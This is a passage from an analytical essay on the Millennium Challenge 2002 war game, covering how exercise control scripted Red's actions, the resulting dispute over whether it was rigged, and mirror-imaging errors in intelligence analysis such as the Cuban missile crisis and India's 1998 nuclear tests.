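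According to Van Riper, control based its figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF, or joint task force, was Blue's whole force). Kernan gave Zenko much the same reason, saying he told control to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to make a landing that needed a fleet. Jones reports another explanation, that an adjudicator decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. As with the two accounts of the Midway games, the difference is between cancelling an attack's effect and ruling the attack impossible. Kernan's explanation has better support, since he headed the command and gave the order himself.

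The expert's count was also flawed. After the battle, someone discovered that a fault in the way the simulations were joined had prevented Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down any missiles launched from aircraft.

The expert corrected for this by deleting all the hits from air-launched missiles, as if Blue had shot down every one. This removed only the cruiser *Antietam* from his list, because all the other ships had taken enough damage from other weapons to stay on it. The correction favors Blue, because it assumes perfect shooting and ignores the interceptors that Blue would have used up on the air-launched missiles and could not then have fired at the other missiles.

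But it does not deal with two other problems Kernan described. The first was the ships' position. The real ships had to stay in approved lanes near the American coast, and the system moved their simulated counterparts to match. A fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon suddenly sat within sight of Red's shore, and "that's about the time he attacked".

The second problem was the ships' own last-ditch defences. The Navy's simulation had been written for war on the open sea. When operators switched it on in a waterway full of merchant ships, with airliners overhead, the automatic defences began attacking both, so control turned those defences off. Kernan said this might explain the losses to cruise missiles, but he had not yet looked into it.

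These problems affect missiles fired from land and from ships, which the expert's correction did not change. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) identifies another problem in a Navy experiment that ran inside Millennium Challenge. A ship could be lost because the person at its simulation console handled it badly, however good Blue's organisation and planning were.

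The expert's total is therefore a poor forecast of what such an attack would do to a real fleet, and may well be too high. But control's figure of four is not a forecast, because it was based on how many ships Blue needed for the landing. Control could instead have corrected the expert's total for the ships' position and defences and reached a number between the two.

### Three night rules in six days

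Soon after the strike, control changed the rule that limited Red's attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m.

At 5.17 p.m. on 28 July control sent a more detailed version. Red's troops could move at night but not begin a major battle. Red's ships could not move, and its submarines could not attack. If Red detected Blue ships moving, it could engage them, but control added that this was not supposed to happen because Blue was not going to move.

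Ten hours later, at 3.40 a.m. on 29 July, control replaced this with a third version. Both sides could now move on land and at sea. Red's ground forces still could not start a fight, "but Blue may". At sea, Red could attack only Blue ships that moved into range, and it could not stalk them.

Zenko writes that neither side could begin an attack at night. This does not match the last rule, which clearly favored one side on land. According to Zenko, the final report acknowledged that the changes caused some confusion and may have given Blue an advantage. Van Riper thought nobody should use results from the night shift to judge the concepts, but he considered the changes themselves a small matter that had distracted his staff for two days.

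### Orders around Red's commander

In a more serious intervention on 29 July, the exercise director began giving "commander's guidance" directly to the officer who ran Red's forces in the simulation and played Van Riper's chief of staff. The stated reason was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a landing. Control therefore had to rearrange Red's forces to keep the simulated war on the real troops' timetable.

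Two of that day's messages show how control managed Red's radars. Air defence radars are hard to find until they transmit, when an enemy can locate and attack them. At 4.10 p.m. control listed Red's remaining batteries and noted which were "illuminating", or transmitting. Under the plan, Red's radars would first illuminate for thirteen hours and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". Control would then spend two hours switching off whatever Blue had failed to destroy. Red's coastal missile batteries were also illuminating, which the sender thought might be overkill.

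In the second message, sent at 8.32 p.m., the sender wrote that control was "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of forces at the landing sites. One battery, at Ajo, was still active near the paratroopers' route, and it looked as if control would have to turn it off. The sender added that the decision was not up to the colonels and contractors, and that a brigadier general would have to confirm it.

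These orders guaranteed that Blue would clear the route, so its success has no value as evidence. Blue's staff may not have known how successful their earlier attacks had been. Van Riper wrote that attacks before 30 July had destroyed all of Red's SA-20s, but that Blue's damage assessment had apparently missed this.

According to Zenko's interviews, Red was preparing to shoot down the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft that was still five years from service and shows up clearly on radar, when control forbade it. Van Riper found that his chief of staff was receiving conflicting orders and complained to Kernan. Kernan told him that he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have done what he did. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

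Red's commander had led the force for about five full days, and the night rule barred major attacks for half of each day. He was therefore free to start one during roughly 60 of the event's 552 hours, or 11%.

### Chemical weapons

On the day control began to bypass him, Van Riper said that he would use sarin on 30 July if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused, saying this did not fit the general's persona. Van Riper replied in his report that his assigned persona clearly included using chemical weapons in exactly this situation.

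Red's chief of staff, now acting as commander, asked again on 1 August. This time control said the event was classified only as secret, and Blue's response to a chemical attack would involve more highly classified matters. Two days later Blue's senior mentor, a retired officer advising Bell's side, took over placing Red's chemical weapons.

In September Kernan gave a third reason: the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war Blue would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the training areas for that. He also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". If Red timed its chemical attack by the exercise timetable, it used knowledge a real enemy would not have had.

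The three reasons are compatible, but only the first concerns the enemy. If a shortage of aircraft was the real obstacle, control could have told Red so and recorded that Blue had been spared a chemical attack. Instead, control told Red's commander that the character he was playing would not carry out the attack, which presented the shortage as a claim about how a foreign general thinks.

### Raids, surrenders and a scheduled death

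By early August control was writing outcomes as well as limiting Red's choices.

Blue planned a special forces raid on a terrorist group called Black Star and an associated fishing company. At a review on 1 August, Bell presented the plan as a sign that the operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information had come straight from a special operations cell in control, and staff later worked backwards to connect the plan with the assessment's database. Control then wrote a second raid, arranging the intelligence and gathering the targets in one place. Kernan told reporters that control had to "force the issue" of a raid because it wanted to see how fast Blue could plan one and cared less about whether Blue won.

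On 5 August Blue bombed Red's last store of chemical warheads, to avoid losing more troops in a ground attack. Control ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and caused no casualties. Kernan may have been referring to this attack when he described a strike that used the wrong munition on a weapons store and would have had "horrific effects" on civilians. If so, the ruling removed one of the exercise's more useful lessons.

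The same day, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough force to be confident of taking all four disputed islands. Control told Red to script a surrender on two of them, so that Blue would only have to attack the other two. Van Riper offered three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, the operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate, or the simulation had left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second would count against the concept, since the others would be faults in the exercise. The scripted surrender made it impossible to find out which explanation was correct.

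Finally, control arranged the death of Red's commander. Blue was trying to kill him, so on 1 August Red placed his location in the simulation, but Blue's sensors and analysts could not find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day, and on 9 August Blue's special forces killed him.

For several days the joint force did not know where the enemy's leader was, although he could have been found, and control responded by telling the force his location. This was arguably the clearest result of the later stage. It bore directly on the first of USJFCOM's published objectives for the experiment, which was to assess whether the joint force could establish and maintain "knowledge superiority".

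### Van Riper's grades

After nearly every item in his report, Van Riper wrote in brackets how much it would affect an assessment of the concepts, a judgement he called subjective. The table lists these judgements for control's main interventions, including some made before the strike.

| Date (2002) | What control did | Van Riper's grade of the effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 July | Let Blue deploy unhindered and barred Red's mines and missile attacks during the 17-day gap | Moderate |
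| From 24 July | Barred Red from starting significant attacks at night | Significant |
| From 24 July | Tied Red's ballistic missiles to set firing times with advance notice | Significant |
| First two days | Stopped Red from blurring whether the rogue general was acting for his government | Significant |
| 27 and 28 July | Refused requests for terrorists to shoot down a chartered airliner and for Red to down a tanker aircraft | Moderate to significant |
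| After the first strike | Ruled that four ships were destroyed | No single grade; he expected the assessment to differ according to whether analysts used the simulation's results or control's |
| 28 and 29 July | Changed the night rules twice | Minimal |
| From 29 July | Sent orders around Red's commander, including orders on radars and troop numbers | Very significant |
| 29 July to 3 August | Refused chemical weapons twice, then took over their location | Significant |
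| Around 1 August | Supplied the intelligence for one raid and constructed another | Significant, if analysts ignored the artificiality |
| 5 August | Ruled that bombs destroyed a chemical store completely and without casualties | Minimal |
| 5 August | Ordered a scripted surrender on two islands | Moderate alone; very significant together with the other scripting |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the location and death of Red's commander | Very significant |

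The grades measure how much harder an intervention made it to judge Blue's concepts, not how much it helped Blue win. For example, when control refused to let Red shoot down the airliner, it explained that the computer processing Blue's deployment schedule had too little spare memory and could not stop to account for a lost aircraft. Losing one airliner would hardly have decided the war, but the refusal meant that Blue's planners never had to deal with an interrupted deployment.

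Adding up the grades would also count some effects twice. The orders that began on 29 July shaped everything afterwards, so the islands and the commander's death are partly consequences of orders already in the table. Van Riper had an interest in making the list look bad, but he gave low grades to several items he could have complained about, such as the changing night rules and the poor imitation of the world's press, which makes the high grades somewhat more believable.

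Gallup and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the joint organisers had chosen "nearly complete free-play" over scripted events. They regretted this choice because they could not reset the conditions and run anything twice. They were studying how Blue's naval staff made plans, and that staff may not have known that someone was telling Red's radar crews when to transmit. Their description may fit the first few days, or the exercise as Blue saw it. It is hard to reconcile with control's later messages, or with the final report, quoted by Zenko, in which USJFCOM itself wrote that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

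## The dispute over what Millennium Challenge 2002 showed

According to Zenko, the final report containing that admission became public only in 2010. In the summer of 2002, the officers in charge told reporters that nobody had rigged the exercise.

### The argument in public

After Unified Vision 2001, Joint Forces Command issued a press release with Van Riper's name on it that, he told Zenko, validated "a concept that had failed". He did not want that to happen again. On 12 August 2002, with three days of Millennium Challenge left, he e-mailed friends to complain that a free-play game had turned into a scripted exercise. The online magazine Slate quotes him as writing that this had prevented anyone from properly assessing the new concepts.

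Somebody leaked the e-mail to the *Army Times*, which published a story by Sean Naylor on 16 August. According to the extract in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Recommended reading* (2008), Naylor wrote that the game was rigged so that it appeared to validate the ideas it was supposed to test.

Van Riper's criticism was narrower than the word "rigged" suggests. The concepts were meant to defeat an enemy who thinks and adapts, but Blue did not face one from 29 July onward, so its later successes were not evidence that the concepts worked. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, he found it "difficult to see" how anyone could use a scripted event to assess them. He accepted that the event might have helped to develop some procedures, as a training exercise would. He also declined to judge the services' own technical trials, because Red could not observe them.

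The Pentagon quickly defended the exercise. Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 20 August that "the money was well spent" and that he absolutely believed nobody had rigged the event. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had falsified the results but acknowledged some scripting. The online commentary *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* reproduces his remarks that nothing so large could be organised without it, and that Van Riper had been free in some parts and constrained in others.

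Kernan gave the fullest defence, at the September briefing. He cited the 36-hour limit on the transport aircraft and the services' need for some of their equipment in operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said Red could think freely but had to act within limits. Cash, who had once commanded the National Training Center, said the opposing force's commander there was likewise "free-thinking always" but was one of the conditions under which other units trained.

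Kernan also said that Van Riper had concentrated on Red, had not wanted further information, and so did not know why control made some of its decisions. This seems hard to reconcile with Kernan's other complaint, that Van Riper knew exactly when certain things had to happen. Perhaps Van Riper knew the timetable but not the reasons for it.

The defence also conflicted with what Kernan had promised. Before the event he told reporters that "this is free play" and that the opposing force could win. In September he said he wished he had not used the phrase. According to Zenko, after Van Riper complained about Unified Vision, he too had been promised that the next year's event would be honest and free.

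### Rigging and scripting

In September, a reporter suggested to Kernan that the exercise controllers had arranged the outcome to validate the concepts. He replied "emphatically" that the command had not preconceived anything. But the command wrote in its final report that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory".

Both statements could be true. The final report describes constraints that built up "as the exercise progressed", and the controllers could have begun scripting the outcome in late July without having planned one in June. Van Riper himself said the result was preordained from 31 July at the latest. The organisers did fix the landing beforehand, because the troops were booked for it.

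The argument about rigging is therefore mostly about intentions, which do not affect the result's value as evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks the concepts have an even chance of working, and that in free play Blue would win 80% of the time if they work and 40% if they don't. A Blue victory in free play should raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 67%. If control ensures that Blue wins either way, the figure should stay at 50%, even if control did not mean to deceive anybody and only wanted to get the paratroopers out of their aircraft on time.

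### Was it right to restore the ships?

Pace made the best argument for restoring the ships. He said that if he were killed on the first day, he could sit idle for the next 13 days, or he could be brought back to life and provide "13 more days' worth of experiment". *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, which is critical of much of the official account, accepts this argument. It is hard to reject, because thousands of people had come to practise a landing, and ending the experiment at its first surprise would have wasted most of what was spent on it.

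However, Pace's argument holds only if the remaining days were an experiment. Exercise controllers began bypassing Red's commander about two days after the strike, so restoring Blue's forces added very little time against an opponent free to make its own decisions.

Control also made a mistake in how it recorded the reset. It ruled that only four ships had sunk, when it could have kept the expert's assessment, announced that it was returning the ships to play, and corrected the assessment later as faults in the simulation came to light. Van Riper wrote that similar gaps between the simulation's results and control's rulings continued throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces. Anyone analysing the event had to choose between two versions of the war, one from flawed models and the other from rulings made to keep the exercise on schedule.

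In October 2002 the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* compared the affair with the Japanese games before Midway, where, by its account, umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. The comparison is unfair to Kernan on motive, because he had a practical reason for restoring the ships, and Bell, who had lost them, talked openly about the defeat.

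### Was it right to go on directing Red?

The shortage of aircraft justifies some of the orders to Red. A real parachute drop can't wait three days for Blue to find one more radar, so the exercise controllers had to clear the route or cancel the jump.

But 36 hours is about 6.5% of the 552-hour event. Preparing the landing would have taken longer than the landing itself, so a fair allowance might be several days. Even that would not account for the scripted surrender on the two islands in August, or the scripted death of Red's commander. No aircraft were waiting on the surrender. According to Van Riper, control wanted it to focus Blue's planning, which is a reasonable aim for training a staff.

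Kernan also answered more generally that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise, and that an experimenter has to interfere more. Experimenters do have to control conditions, but the controllers of Millennium Challenge also decided some of the results, including whether Red's radars survived, whether the islands held out and whether Blue found the enemy leader. Van Riper's complaint is therefore stronger if Millennium Challenge was above all an experiment, as Kernan insisted.

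Cash seems to have understood this well. He told reporters that as an experimenter he wanted a concept to fail, and worked hard to make it fail, so that his staff could find out why. That attitude is hard to reconcile with the orders control was sending Red in August.

A directed Red does no harm for some questions. For example, a scripted target is good enough for timing how fast a staff can plan a raid, as Kernan wanted to do, but it can't show whether the staff would have found the target.

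### What the command could claim

Zenko writes that senior officials reacted to the leak by emphasising that the event had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The trade magazine SIGNAL likewise reported that participants "tested and validated" joint and service concepts. In the opening summary of its final report, USJFCOM called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far.

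Kernan himself made a more modest claim in September, when he said that only two of the four primary concepts were "sort of certified". He presumably meant the standing joint headquarters (a permanent cell of about 55 specialists who could join an existing staff in a crisis) and a group that linked the commander with civilian agencies. He said that effects-based operations needed more work and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet.

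Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, argued at greater length that the event was a success. Grover Myers was a retired Air Force officer who worked for the command as an analyst, and his article appeared in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. He noted that 23 workshops and 16 smaller experiments had preceded the event. He described the opposing force as aggressive, and wrote that most participants judged the event a success and that several commands were already using its tools. He conceded that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations across the whole force or on the scale the command wanted, but thought they could within the decade if the Pentagon acted on the recommendations.

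Like Kernan, Myers listed effects-based operations and operational net assessment among the things that needed refinement. The hypothesis was that Blue could win quickly if it had the new headquarters, a working net assessment and effects-based operations. If two of those three were not ready, the event never met the hypothesis's conditions, so neither a Blue defeat nor even a fair Blue victory would have shown whether it was true. Myers's forecast for the decade may have been reasonable, but it rested more on his confidence in the ideas than on anything Blue did in August.

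Some results remain useful despite the constraints on Red because they hardly depend on the enemy. During the landing, Bell commanded partly from a transport aircraft, using a communications system that had cost about $500,000. Kernan said that Bell could reach more than 400 planners and commanders and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. That result did not depend on whether Red's radars were on, although an enemy who could jam the link might have changed it. Bell's corps also joined the project with less than two weeks' notice, and the cell of specialists turned its staff into a joint headquarters in days, which Kernan said had previously taken weeks or months. This unplanned test is decent evidence that such a headquarters can form quickly, though the same headquarters then failed to anticipate Red's attack.

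The Defense Science Board (2003) divided the stronger results from the weaker ones in much the same way in a report on joint experimentation. Its task force found the results on the headquarters, the shared planning tools and the linking of simulations among the strongest. It was not persuaded that the event had revealed much new about effects-based operations, and its members "had trouble grasping" what an operational net assessment was. They also could not tell how far the event had included threats to Blue's access to the region, and they complained that the command's presentations did not separate what had happened from interpretations and opinions. The task force looked only at results, from short presentations, and did not examine how the command had designed or run the event, so its praise does not answer criticisms of the exercise controllers.

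The Defense Science Board's other report of that month, on red teams, gave the harsher verdict that Millennium Challenge was "more demonstration than experiment". The Board wrote that the orchestration of events had prevented free play. It introduced the passage by mentioning the concerns of Van Riper, who had commanded Red, so the verdict probably draws heavily on his views and should not count as a second, independent finding. The command's own admission is better evidence because it went against the command's interests.

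Millennium Challenge provides weaker support for broad claims about Blue's weapons than for claims about its headquarters. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general who led Blue's air component said that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. But the simulation had made Red's best missiles too easy to hit, and the exercise's controllers later ordered Red to let its radars transmit and be struck. Stealth aircraft may well be able to do what he said, but the exercise provides little evidence that they can.

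However, Van Riper's rule that scripted events cannot be used to assess concepts is a little too strong. Nearly all of control's help went to Blue, so Blue's failures are informative even though its successes show little. Blue's net assessment missed the coming strike, and Blue could not find Red's commander without control's help. Both are evidence against the concept as it stood in 2002, and Cash accepted the first.

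Another of Van Riper's arguments of this kind is less convincing. He wrote that Blue's campaign was neither rapid nor decisive, since Blue took 23 days to bring in enough forces and start its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. But the exercise calendar strongly influenced when Blue's forces arrived and when the war stopped, so these results can't prove that the concept worked or that it failed.

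### Conflicting aims

Zenko's account lies between the two camps. He thinks the event was bound to go wrong because Congress had demanded so much of it, the participants misunderstood its objectives, and lines of authority kept shifting. Van Riper arrived wanting to win outright and expose weaknesses in the concepts, while the command and Rumsfeld's office were already determined to validate them.

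The exercise's competing purposes explain the dispute better than a plot to rig it does. Congress wanted live forces and simulation together, so a single event had to train paratroopers, test a theory of war and try out dozens of devices. Once Red sank the fleet that was supposed to carry the landing force, the event could not satisfy everyone. Kernan later told Rumsfeld that anyone who wanted to repeat the event must give it proper resources and be willing to cancel it if national priorities changed.

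Conflicting aims made interruptions likely, but they did not oblige the command to promise free play beforehand or anyone to announce afterwards that every concept had passed.

Zenko also argues that people learned from the strike. Bell called it a "eureka" moment for the use of red teams and estimated that he set up at least 20 in later commands. That is good evidence that the defeat changed one influential officer's habits. Zenko adds that Blue applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off later ones. This is weaker evidence of learning, because exercise control was directing Red by then. He also found that Rumsfeld and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news.

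He concludes that the event was highly useful after all, because it gave people the opposite impression of military transformation from the one its sponsors intended. This seems generous for an event that cost $250 million, since Bell learned most of his lessons in the first few days, when Red could act freely, and those lessons did not require a landing. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) were more critical, writing in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers of wargaming had used the event for over a decade as an example of how not to design or run a wargame, and that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had served on the Red side, so he was not a neutral judge either.

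### Could Red have sunk a real fleet?

The strike does not show that it could, because the simulation had put Blue's ships within sight of the shore and the exercise controllers had switched off their last-ditch defences.

Red may also have had the secrecy of couriers without much of the delay, an advantage that people mention less often. In a real war, couriers are slow, and a commander who relied on them would struggle to coordinate coastal missiles, ships and aircraft within minutes. In the exercise, Van Riper's staff were close at hand, and he kept track of events through briefings and by visiting his air, land and sea commanders in their rooms.

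Blue's task included clearing mines and landing troops around a narrow strait, and ships cannot do all of that from far away. This weakens Kernan's point that the Navy would normally fight from over the horizon. A reporter asked Cash whether the event was supposed to test fighting in crowded coastal waters, which the Navy said it wanted to do. Cash said he did not think so and mentioned the faults in the models, but then asked why the staff had not anticipated any of it and acted.

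The safest inference from 27 July is that Blue's staff had warnings of a coordinated missile attack and failed to act on them. No fault in the missile models can explain that failure. According to Zenko, the final report attributes much of the surprise to Blue's having stuck closely to well-known American tactics. The single run had known faults, so it is poor evidence of how many ships a real attack would have sunk. It was a good reason to investigate further, which would have required running the attack again with the ships properly placed and their defences working, and then varying the number of missiles.

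### Popular versions and missing pages

The story has improved with retelling, and several common versions go beyond the documents or contradict them.

- **Speedboats sank the fleet.** In Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, missiles confuse the radar and then explosive-laden boats take out 19 ships. Van Riper's own report contradicts this.
- **Blue suffered 20,000 casualties.** This figure appears in the same article. Neither Van Riper's report as released, nor the September briefing, nor Zenko's account gives a casualty total.
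- **Red was a low-tech insurgency.** The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) emphasises commercial ships and other unconventional means. Red did use those, but it also had modern missiles, and Kernan said that it relied mainly on conventional forces.
- **Van Riper walked out.** Nextgov, citing the *Army Times*, reported that he quit midway. He gave up only the command.
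- **America lost the game to Iran.** This version spread on Reddit and X in early 2026, during the American operation against Iran, and it supplied the title of HotAir's *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026). The organisers did not name the country. Zenko says people took it to be Iraq or Iran, and Van Riper's report puts the disputed islands in "the SOH", presumably the Strait of Hormuz, which suggests Iran. But Blue lost a battle and then won the event, with control's help. Whether the defeat improved American performance 24 years later is a question about those 24 years, and the records of 2002 cannot answer it.

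In September 2002 Kernan expected that much of Van Riper's report would be releasable. The version that the Pentagon released in 2024 still has gaps. The page on ship losses has headings for the number of missiles of each type, total hits and warhead weights, but no figures. Without them, outsiders cannot work out how close Blue's defences came to coping with the missiles. The Pentagon also removed part of a passage on how Blue destroyed twelve Red ballistic missiles in 13 minutes on 27 July, so it is unclear what Van Riper thought was wrong with that result.

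It is also uncertain when control settled the ending. Van Riper wrote that the result was preordained from at least 31 July and referred readers to e-mails in an attachment. The control messages he quotes in the report itself are all from 28 and 29 July. They show control clearing a path for the landing, but not who decided that Blue would win the war.

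## Mirror-imaging, or expecting the enemy to reason as we do

At least one mistake in Millennium Challenge 2002 came from an assumption about Red that nobody had ordered the staff to make. Staff in Control's intelligence-scripting cell used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks had affected Red's communications. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, they were convinced that once Blue had destroyed certain parts of the network, Red would automatically switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept.

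Red was using couriers and signal lamps to avoid that. Van Riper also discouraged phone use except for routine matters, and his people encoded even those calls. Blue's operational net assessment already described these methods, but the cell's staff gave up their belief only after detailed briefings.

This account is Van Riper's. The staff's guess was plausible, since people often do use a phone when the radio fails, but the staff were wrong to treat it as certain. If they had continued to do so, control could have given Blue intercepts of calls that Red never made, which would have made Blue's analysts look better than they were.

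### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and wrote in 1961 that Soviets saw America curiously like Americans saw the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor. He called this a "mirror image" (Abbe, 2026, *Perceiving a Competitor*, US Army War College Press).

This is easy to confuse with *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that the other side thinks as we do. Someone who believes that the enemy is uniquely aggressive may hold a mirror image of the enemy's belief about them, but is not mirror-imaging, because they assume that the enemy thinks differently.

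In *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979), the British strategy scholar Ken Booth argued more broadly that strategists see other nations through the assumptions of their own culture. He distinguished two things that people call ethnocentrism. One is the feeling that one's own group is superior. The other is the habit of applying one's own frame of reference to everybody else, which can lead officers to misread even an enemy they admire.

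In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer (1999) described mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know what another government is thinking assumes that it will do what the United States would do in similar circumstances. In 1977, for instance, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy on whom it could effectively use a nuclear weapon. Those who knew least about the country were the most inclined to make this argument, which fits Heuer's explanation. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons before giving them up.

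Heuer wrote that mirror-imaging may be the only option left when an analyst has no insight into the other side's thinking, but that nobody should put much confidence in the result.

Experience corrects mirror-imaging less than one might hope. Heuer pointed out that analysts get little systematic feedback, and that even when a forecast comes true, they rarely know whether it was for the reasons they gave. For the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), the anthropologist Rob Johnston conducted 489 interviews, observed analysts at work and ran focus groups. He found no standard method of analysis. Most commonly, analysts brainstormed a little, starting from what their office had written before, which favoured confirming earlier views. An assumption about an enemy could therefore outlast the person who first made it and pass into the doctrine that an opposing force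 has to follow.

Johnston began his research four days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and warned that angry people may have an agenda. His interviews are better evidence of how offices worked than of how often analysts mirror-imaged.

### Four things to project onto an enemy

People can project their values, tolerance of loss, procedures or knowledge onto an enemy. Each kind of projection produces a different error, as the following invented example illustrates.

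Suppose that Red can either harass Blue's ships or launch a full strike on them. Red scores each option as follows:

score = gain − *k* × Red's own losses

The number *k* measures how much a side minds losing its forces. Blue's planners mind a good deal and have a *k* of 1, while Red's *k* is 0.2.

| Option | Gain | Red's losses | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
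| Full strike | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Blue's planners project their own *tolerance of loss* onto Red. Using their own *k*, they calculate that Red will prefer harassment to a full strike by 2 to 1, so they prepare for harassment. Red actually prefers the full strike by 8.2 to 2.8, and launches it.

The two options are equally good for Red when *k* is 0.875, so Red would strike even if it were not fanatical and minded losses only slightly less than Blue does.

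A mistake about *values* affects Blue's estimate of the gain. Blue's planners may have set the gain at 10 by counting the ships Red would sink. If Red's leader also wants the prestige of having fought back, and counts the gain as 12, the strike scores 3 and beats harassment even with a *k* of 1.

*Knowledge* affects the losses Red expects. Blue's planners know that their new defences would inflict losses of 9 on Red, but they may forget that Red doesn't know the defences exist. If Red expects to lose only 7, the strike again scores 3.

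*Procedures* determine which options Blue's planners put in the table. They may leave out the strike because their own forces would need hours of radio traffic to coordinate one, and Blue would hear such traffic from Red. If Red uses couriers and signal lamps instead, it has an option the planners never scored. The belief about Red's phones in 2002 was a projection of this kind.

After the strike, Blue's planners will know that they were wrong, but not which of the four mistakes they made. Which one it was matters if they want to prevent another attack. Against a Red with a *k* of 0.2, they would have to raise Red's losses from 9 to more than 36 before Red preferred harassment. If Red had underestimated the defences, they would only have to let Red find out how strong the defences were.

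According to Heuer, Americans in 1941 believed that Japan wished to avoid war at all costs because it recognised American military superiority. Japanese leaders knew a good deal about American industrial strength and attacked anyway. The Americans had misjudged how the Japanese would act on that knowledge, given Japan's aims and the losses it was prepared to accept.

The formula is a simplification and may not suit every enemy. It treats Red as one person making a calculation, whereas a real government may have factions that want different things. It also uses a single *k* for all losses, though a dictator might readily accept the loss of soldiers but carefully protect the regime's security police.

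### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies completed a special estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They accepted that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by putting nuclear missiles there. But they judged that this would break with Soviet practice and would mean that Moscow had become far more willing than before to take risks with the United States. Soviet ships had already begun delivering the missiles. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

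Sherman Kent chaired the board that prepared such estimates, and in 1964 he defended this one in the CIA's own journal. He argued that the analysts had missed the decision because they could not believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake. Kent thought the crisis had proved that the decision was a mistake.

Khrushchev did have to remove the missiles, although he got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Even if Kent was right that deploying the missiles was a mistake, that is a weak defence of the forecast. The analysts had to predict what Khrushchev would do, including any mistakes he would not recognise in advance.

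Of the four projections, the analysts seem to have gone wrong on two, risk and knowledge. They got Soviet values roughly right, since they saw what Moscow stood to gain. Officials in Washington knew that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, and they could easily assume that Khrushchev knew it too. But President Kennedy issued his public warnings only in September, when the operation was well under way.

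The case is only partly an example of mirror-imaging. The analysts relied heavily on the Soviet Union's own record of caution abroad, as a critic of mirror-imaging would tell them to do. They were wrong because Khrushchev departed from that record.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected the truth in August, because Soviet troops were installing anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba and he thought the missiles must be there to protect something important. Most of his analysts gave more weight to their general view of Soviet policy. Abraham Ben-Zvi, whose work Heuer summarises, found the same preference in five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of enemy preparations conflicted with an assumption about the enemy's strategy, analysts trusted the assumption. Since Ben-Zvi looked only at failures, his cases do not show how often analysts were right to do this and ignore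 an alarming report. But they suggest that analysts should take such reports more seriously than they usually do.

### The Indian nuclear tests, 1998

American intelligence agencies gave no warning before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. "We did not get it right. Period," wrote the CIA's director, Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*. He had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to investigate the failure.

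Jeremiah's report was secret. The public learned only its tone and general content, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998). But Jeremiah also spoke to reporters, and he blamed what he called the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Analysts had asked why India would give up economic advantages by testing. According to Heuer, they assumed that fear of American sanctions would keep the new Indian government from doing so.

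The Bharatiya Janata Party, which led the new coalition, had put nuclear weapons in its election manifesto, and Jeremiah told reporters that they had all read its aims on the web. Analysts could learn what India's leaders valued from public sources, but they also needed to believe that the leaders meant what they said and that national pride and security could outweigh the loss of aid and trade.

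The analysts also probably did not imagine the United States in India's position. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and an analyst who pictured it with a nuclear-armed China on one border and a hostile Pakistan on another might well have predicted a test. Instead, the analysts seem to have given India the priorities of a rich and secure country. That is a poorer method than asking honestly what one's own government would do in the other's place.

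The assumption had some support. In 1995 American officials had confronted India with evidence that it was preparing a test, and India had held back. But the Indians may have learned from this how much American satellites could see. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a *New York Times* report that the United States might have helped India hide its activity. If so, the failure was partly due to India's knowledge of American surveillance. Better insight into Indian politics would not have made the satellite pictures clearer, though it might have persuaded somebody to look harder.

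### Thinking about a role and acting it out

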